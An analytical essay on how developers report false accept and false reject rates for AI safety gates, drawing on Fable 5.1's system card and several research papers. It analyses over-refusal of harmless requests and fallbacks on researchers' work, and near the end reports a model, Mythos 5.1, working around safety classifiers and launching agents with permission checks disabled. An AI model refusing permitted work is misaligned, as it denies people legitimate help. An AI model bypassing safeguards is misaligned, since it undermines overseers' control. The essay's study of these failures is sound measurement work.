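People who buy, regulate or use a gated system usually have to judge the gate by its developer's published results. Those results often cover only one kind of error, or come from a different gate than the one that blocks people's work.

### What Anthropic publishes

AI labs publish their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, reports refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through the API, with no added instructions, and on its chat site, claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

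| Model | API: helped with harmful requests | API: refused harmless requests | claude.ai: helped with harmful requests | claude.ai: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests and helped with the most harmful ones, so a reader who saw only one of those columns would rank it first or last. On claude.ai, it again refused the fewest harmless requests and was level with Fable 5 on harmful ones. The two settings also give two points on a trade-off curve. For Fable 5.1, the added instructions prevented about nine in ten harmful answers but led it to refuse 0.34% of harmless requests.

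Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.06 percentage points for the 0.34% but none for the 0%. If the margins are 95% intervals, their widths suggest about 35,000 responses per test, which would put the upper bound for the 0% at about 0.01%. The bound would be higher if many responses came from the same prompts.

These rates leave out the gate that users complained about most. Anthropic ran the tests without its production safeguards, including the classifiers that send flagged requests to a weaker model. The 0.34% therefore measures only the model's own refusals, not how often Fable 5.1 as a product turned away harmless work.

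The best-known figure for the classifiers is that Fable 5's triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but this counts correct and false rejections together. Heloir Yan also points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session can be one question in a chat or hundreds of tool calls by an agent, so the average can hide frequent interruptions of long agent runs.

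The launch version blocked almost all biology queries, and the August update cut biology fallbacks by 85%. If people kept asking the same kinds of question, roughly 15% of biology queries may still have fallen back after the update. Some of those fallbacks are intended, because Anthropic means to block research that could serve either medicine or weapons, including virology and molecular design. It therefore does not count a vaccine researcher's blocked question as a false positive, though it may well be one by the researcher's standard.

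### How other fields report the same errors

| Published result | What it counts | Denominator | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | harmless requests refused | harmless test requests | ±0.06 points |
| Fable 5 classifiers at launch | correct and false rejections together | sessions | upper limit only |
| Robot gate of Qin and colleagues | unauthorised actions stopped | simulated unauthorised actions | ±2.7 points |
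| Policy certifier of Jang and colleagues | accepted policies that failed | deployed policies | ±1.1 points |
| Neural network verification competition | cases proved, disproved and unsettled | a fixed list of questions | none needed for that list |
| US emergency braking standard | missed and needless braking | fixed track tests | none, as cars pass or fail |
| IEC 61511, a standard for process plants | failures to act and spurious trips | demands on the system, and years of operation | depends on the component data |

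The robotics and certifier papers report the error that could cause an accident first. Qin and colleagues' abstract reports that the gate stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Their false reject rate was zero, but the test was too easy to reveal false rejections. The verification competition shows unsettled cases better, although its questions are deliberately hard, which exaggerates the share of these cases.

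Of these, the process-plant standard comes closest to treating both errors as part of the design. It grades a shutdown system by its chance of failing to act, and the designer also specifies a maximum rate of spurious trips. The braking standard uses only a few track tests, which can't show how many times a car will brake needlessly per million miles.

### How a low rate can mislead

Easy cases can dilute a false reject rate. Suppose a gate wrongly rejects 20 of 100 harmless requests about computer security, a rate of 20%. If the tester adds 9,900 harmless requests for recipes and travel plans, and the gate accepts them all, the rate falls to 0.2%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one doesn't help a security engineer, because the gate still rejects 20% of the harmless security requests.

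An average can also hide a group whose work the gate almost always blocks, as the example of biologists showed. Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* recounts a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that the model fell back on the first turn of essentially every session, even when the input was "Hello". This is one person's account, but it could be true even if the average fallback rate is below 5%.

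Outside testers can look for such groups. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test of Fable 5 on harmless exam questions from different subjects, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so a published rate needs a date as well as a model name. Outsiders can't easily count rejections that users never see, such as those from the hidden safeguard that Willison (2026) publicized in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

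A third problem is choosing the threshold after seeing the test results. An engineer who sets the threshold at the highest score among the safe test runs will measure a false reject rate of zero, no matter how well the gate works.

The same thing happens with false acceptances. Bhardwaj and colleagues used deliberately damaged work to find and repair weak gates for AI agents. The repaired gates then accepted none of 209 damaged cases, which puts an upper bound of 1.8% on the false accept rate. When they froze the gates and tried a new kind of damage, the rate was 23.3%. They conclude that the first result showed only that the gates had no remaining weaknesses that the old test could detect.

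### Comparing gates at matched coverage

A gate can make fewer mistakes than other gates by giving a verdict on fewer cases. To allow for this, Jang and colleagues adjusted the threshold of each method until it gave a firm verdict, Deploy or No-Deploy, on 85% of policies. They also recorded how often the conventional controller had to take over.

| Method | Deployed policies that failed | Episodes that used the fallback |
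|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues' certifier | 4.8% ±0.9 | 11.4% ±1.2 |
| Straddle gate | 7.2% ±0.9 | 16.4% ±1.5 |
| Deep ensemble gate | 8.2% ±1.0 | 20.2% ±1.8 |
| CPO, a safe training method | 11.8% ±1.2 | 10.6% ±1.4 |

This comparison is fairer than letting each method use its own threshold, and the new certifier still has the lowest failure rate. But its lead over the next-best method is smaller than the paper's discussion suggests, because the discussion gives the other methods' failure rates as 8.2–14.2% and omits the 7.2%.

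Matching coverage does not match the amount of safe work accepted, because No-Deploy verdicts count towards coverage too. In this invented example, two gates each judge 100 policies, 80 of them safe:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 60, of which 3 unsafe | 20, of which 1 unsafe |
| No-Deploy | 25 | 65 |
| Abstain | 15 | 15 |
| Coverage | 85% | 85% |
| Deployed policies that failed | 5% | 5% |
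| Safe policies not deployed | 29% | 76% |

The gates score the same on the two matched measures, but Gate A deploys three times as many safe policies. A better comparison would hold the false accept rate constant and measure the share of safe policies that each gate deploys.

A single matched point can also be noisy. When the researchers loosened the deep ensemble gate to raise its coverage from 79.8% to 85%, its failure rate fell from 8.6% to 8.2%, although a looser gate would normally fail more often. That difference is well within the margins of error. Publishing results at several thresholds would make such noise easier to spot.

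### Counting actions as well as violations

*NOMOS*, the gate that checks agents' tool calls against company policy, is a good example of reporting counts beside percentages. The table covers calls that change something, such as a booking or an order. The last two columns subtract the violations.

| Agent and task | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Clean calls without the gate | Clean calls with the gate |
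|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 119 | 113 |
| Gemma, retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 423 | 542 |
| Llama, airline | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 54 | 26 |

On the airline tasks, both agents' violation rates fell steeply. Gemma made almost as many clean calls as before, while Llama made half as many, and its total calls fell by 93%. The paper also reports that Llama's task success improved significantly, so it was finishing more work with fewer calls. If the paper had reported only the calls, a reader might have suspected that the gate had stopped Llama from working.

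The counts depend on how safety is defined. If one approval from the customer can cover several changes, the violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the gate reduces violations 14-fold instead of 26-fold.

The paper also gives a 95% interval for the lost work. On banking tasks with no attack, the gate reduced completion from 79.2% to 70.8%. The interval for that change runs from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1, and it is this wide because there were only 16 tasks. Reporting only the 8-point loss would hide this uncertainty.

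### A minimum report

These problems suggest nine things that the publisher of a gate's results should include, along with the gate's version and the date of the test:

1. The standard of safety, and who applied it. Without this, readers can't tell whether a blocked vaccine researcher counts as a false rejection.
2. Both error rates, with intervals, at the threshold in use and on cases that played no part in tuning. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more, so either result alone would have misled.
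3. The full trade-off curve. Operators who put different prices on the two errors need different thresholds, and the better gate at one threshold may be the worse one at another.
4. Acceptance volume on the proposals that users really make. Test sets usually have a different mix of easy, borderline and dangerous cases.
5. Rejections per decision, per episode and per hour. Someone planning an eight-hour agent run can't use a rate per chat.
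6. Unknowns, timeouts and crashes, counted separately, because they need different remedies from wrong verdicts.
7. Results for the groups, tasks and rules with the most rejections. By replaying recorded runs, the *NOMOS* team found one draft rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs where the agent had completed its task.
8. The fallback and what happened after it. This includes its safety: paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.
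9. Overrides, and the share of time or work with the gate off. The error rates cover only the proposals that the gate judges.

A small developer may lack the data for a full curve or narrow intervals, but it can still define its standard, describe the fallback, and count timeouts and overrides from an ordinary log. Marking the other items as unmeasured would be more informative than leaving them out.

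### The report filled in for one gate

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity gate has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second AI model then helps determine whether to block it. The table shows how much of the minimum report appears in the system card's cybersecurity chapter. These results describe the September version of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9.

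| Item | What the chapter gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Blocks uses that favour attackers; allows searching source code for flaws, but not compiled programs | How much legitimate work falls in the blocked categories |
| False accept rate | The classifiers "fully saturate" the test of harmful examples | A test hard enough to produce misses |
| False reject rate | Charts of how often the gate blocks defensive work: less than Fable 5's, more than Opus 5's | A human check of the AI grader that labelled the work as defensive |
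| Trade-off curve | A statement that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin | The curve |
| Acceptance volume | Block rates on samples of real traffic | The share of all Fable 5.1 requests accepted |
| Rates per decision, episode and hour | Rates on the sampled traffic only | Rates per session and per hour of use |
| Unknowns and timeouts | Nothing | What happens if a classifier fails to answer |
| Most-rejected groups | Separate results for defensive coding and for finding flaws | Results by profession or type of customer |
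| Fallback | Usually Opus 4.8 | How often users still finished their task |
| Overrides | A programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards | How much work goes through it or moves to other systems |

Sampling real traffic is a strength, but the defensive coding requests came from people using Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whose work may differ from that of Fable's users. The requests about finding flaws came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged, so that sample leaves out anything the probes missed.

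Outside attacks provide some evidence about false acceptances. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan tried to get useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and succeeded on two of the dual-use ones. That is a 2% success rate on dual-use queries, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7%. This rate is for the whole system under repeated attack, so it isn't the classifiers' miss rate.

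Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 provides some of the data for the fallback row. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, so a difference between their scores mostly reflects the gate. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggered its cybersecurity safeguards.

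The share of tasks affected is probably larger than 5.1%, because the fallback model can solve some of them:

lost score = share of tasks affected × drop in success on those tasks

If success on the affected tasks fell by 40 percentage points, the gate would have interfered with about 13% of all tasks. More publishers could run this comparison, since any developer that controls both the model and the gate can test the system with the gate on and off.

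The overrides row also needs to include bypasses by the AI system itself. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic says they were attempts to finish the user's task. They are still bypasses, and a log of only human overrides would leave them out.

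### Whether to set a false reject target

Some developers may prefer to publish only a bound on false acceptances. That bound is the safety claim, and it matters most to people who never chose to use the system, such as pedestrians or people living near a plant. Customers can notice false rejections and switch to another provider. The false rejection rate also changes with the mix of users, so it depends on the deployment as much as on the gate.

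A stronger objection is that a published rate soon becomes a target. Customers compare products by how rarely they refuse, managers ask for a lower rate, and the quickest way to achieve it is to loosen the gate. Detailed results by task could also show attackers where the gate is most lenient.

These are good reasons to be careful with targets, but they don't justify leaving out the false rejection rate. The bound alone can't show that the gate is usable, since a gate that rejected everything would meet it. Customers can't always detect false rejections, especially when the gate hides them. If a developer loosens the gate to improve one number, publishing both lets readers see the effect on the other. Where details would help attackers, the developer can give them to an independent auditor and publish the overall rates.

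Setting a target for the false reject rate is riskier than publishing the rate, because the target may be impossible to meet safely. In the earlier example of a gate that sees only three scores, the lowest possible false reject rate was 30% at a false accept limit of 5%. A manager who demanded 20% would force the engineers to accept two fifths of the medium-scoring proposals, which would triple the false accept rate to 15%. The trade-off curve would show this before anyone committed to the target.

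Under the process-plant standard, a shutdown system has to meet its limit on failures to act, however low its spurious trip rate is. An AI developer could likewise set the false accept limit first, then set a date for reducing false rejections without exceeding that limit. It could reduce them with a better classifier, more computing time for proofs, or training that makes the policy easier to verify. If these methods aren't enough, the developer should keep the false accept limit and report that it missed the target.

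When Fable 5 launched, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline. Anthropic later reduced them, at least in biology. Outsiders could have checked that expectation if Anthropic had published a starting rate, a target date and a promise not to exceed a stated miss rate.
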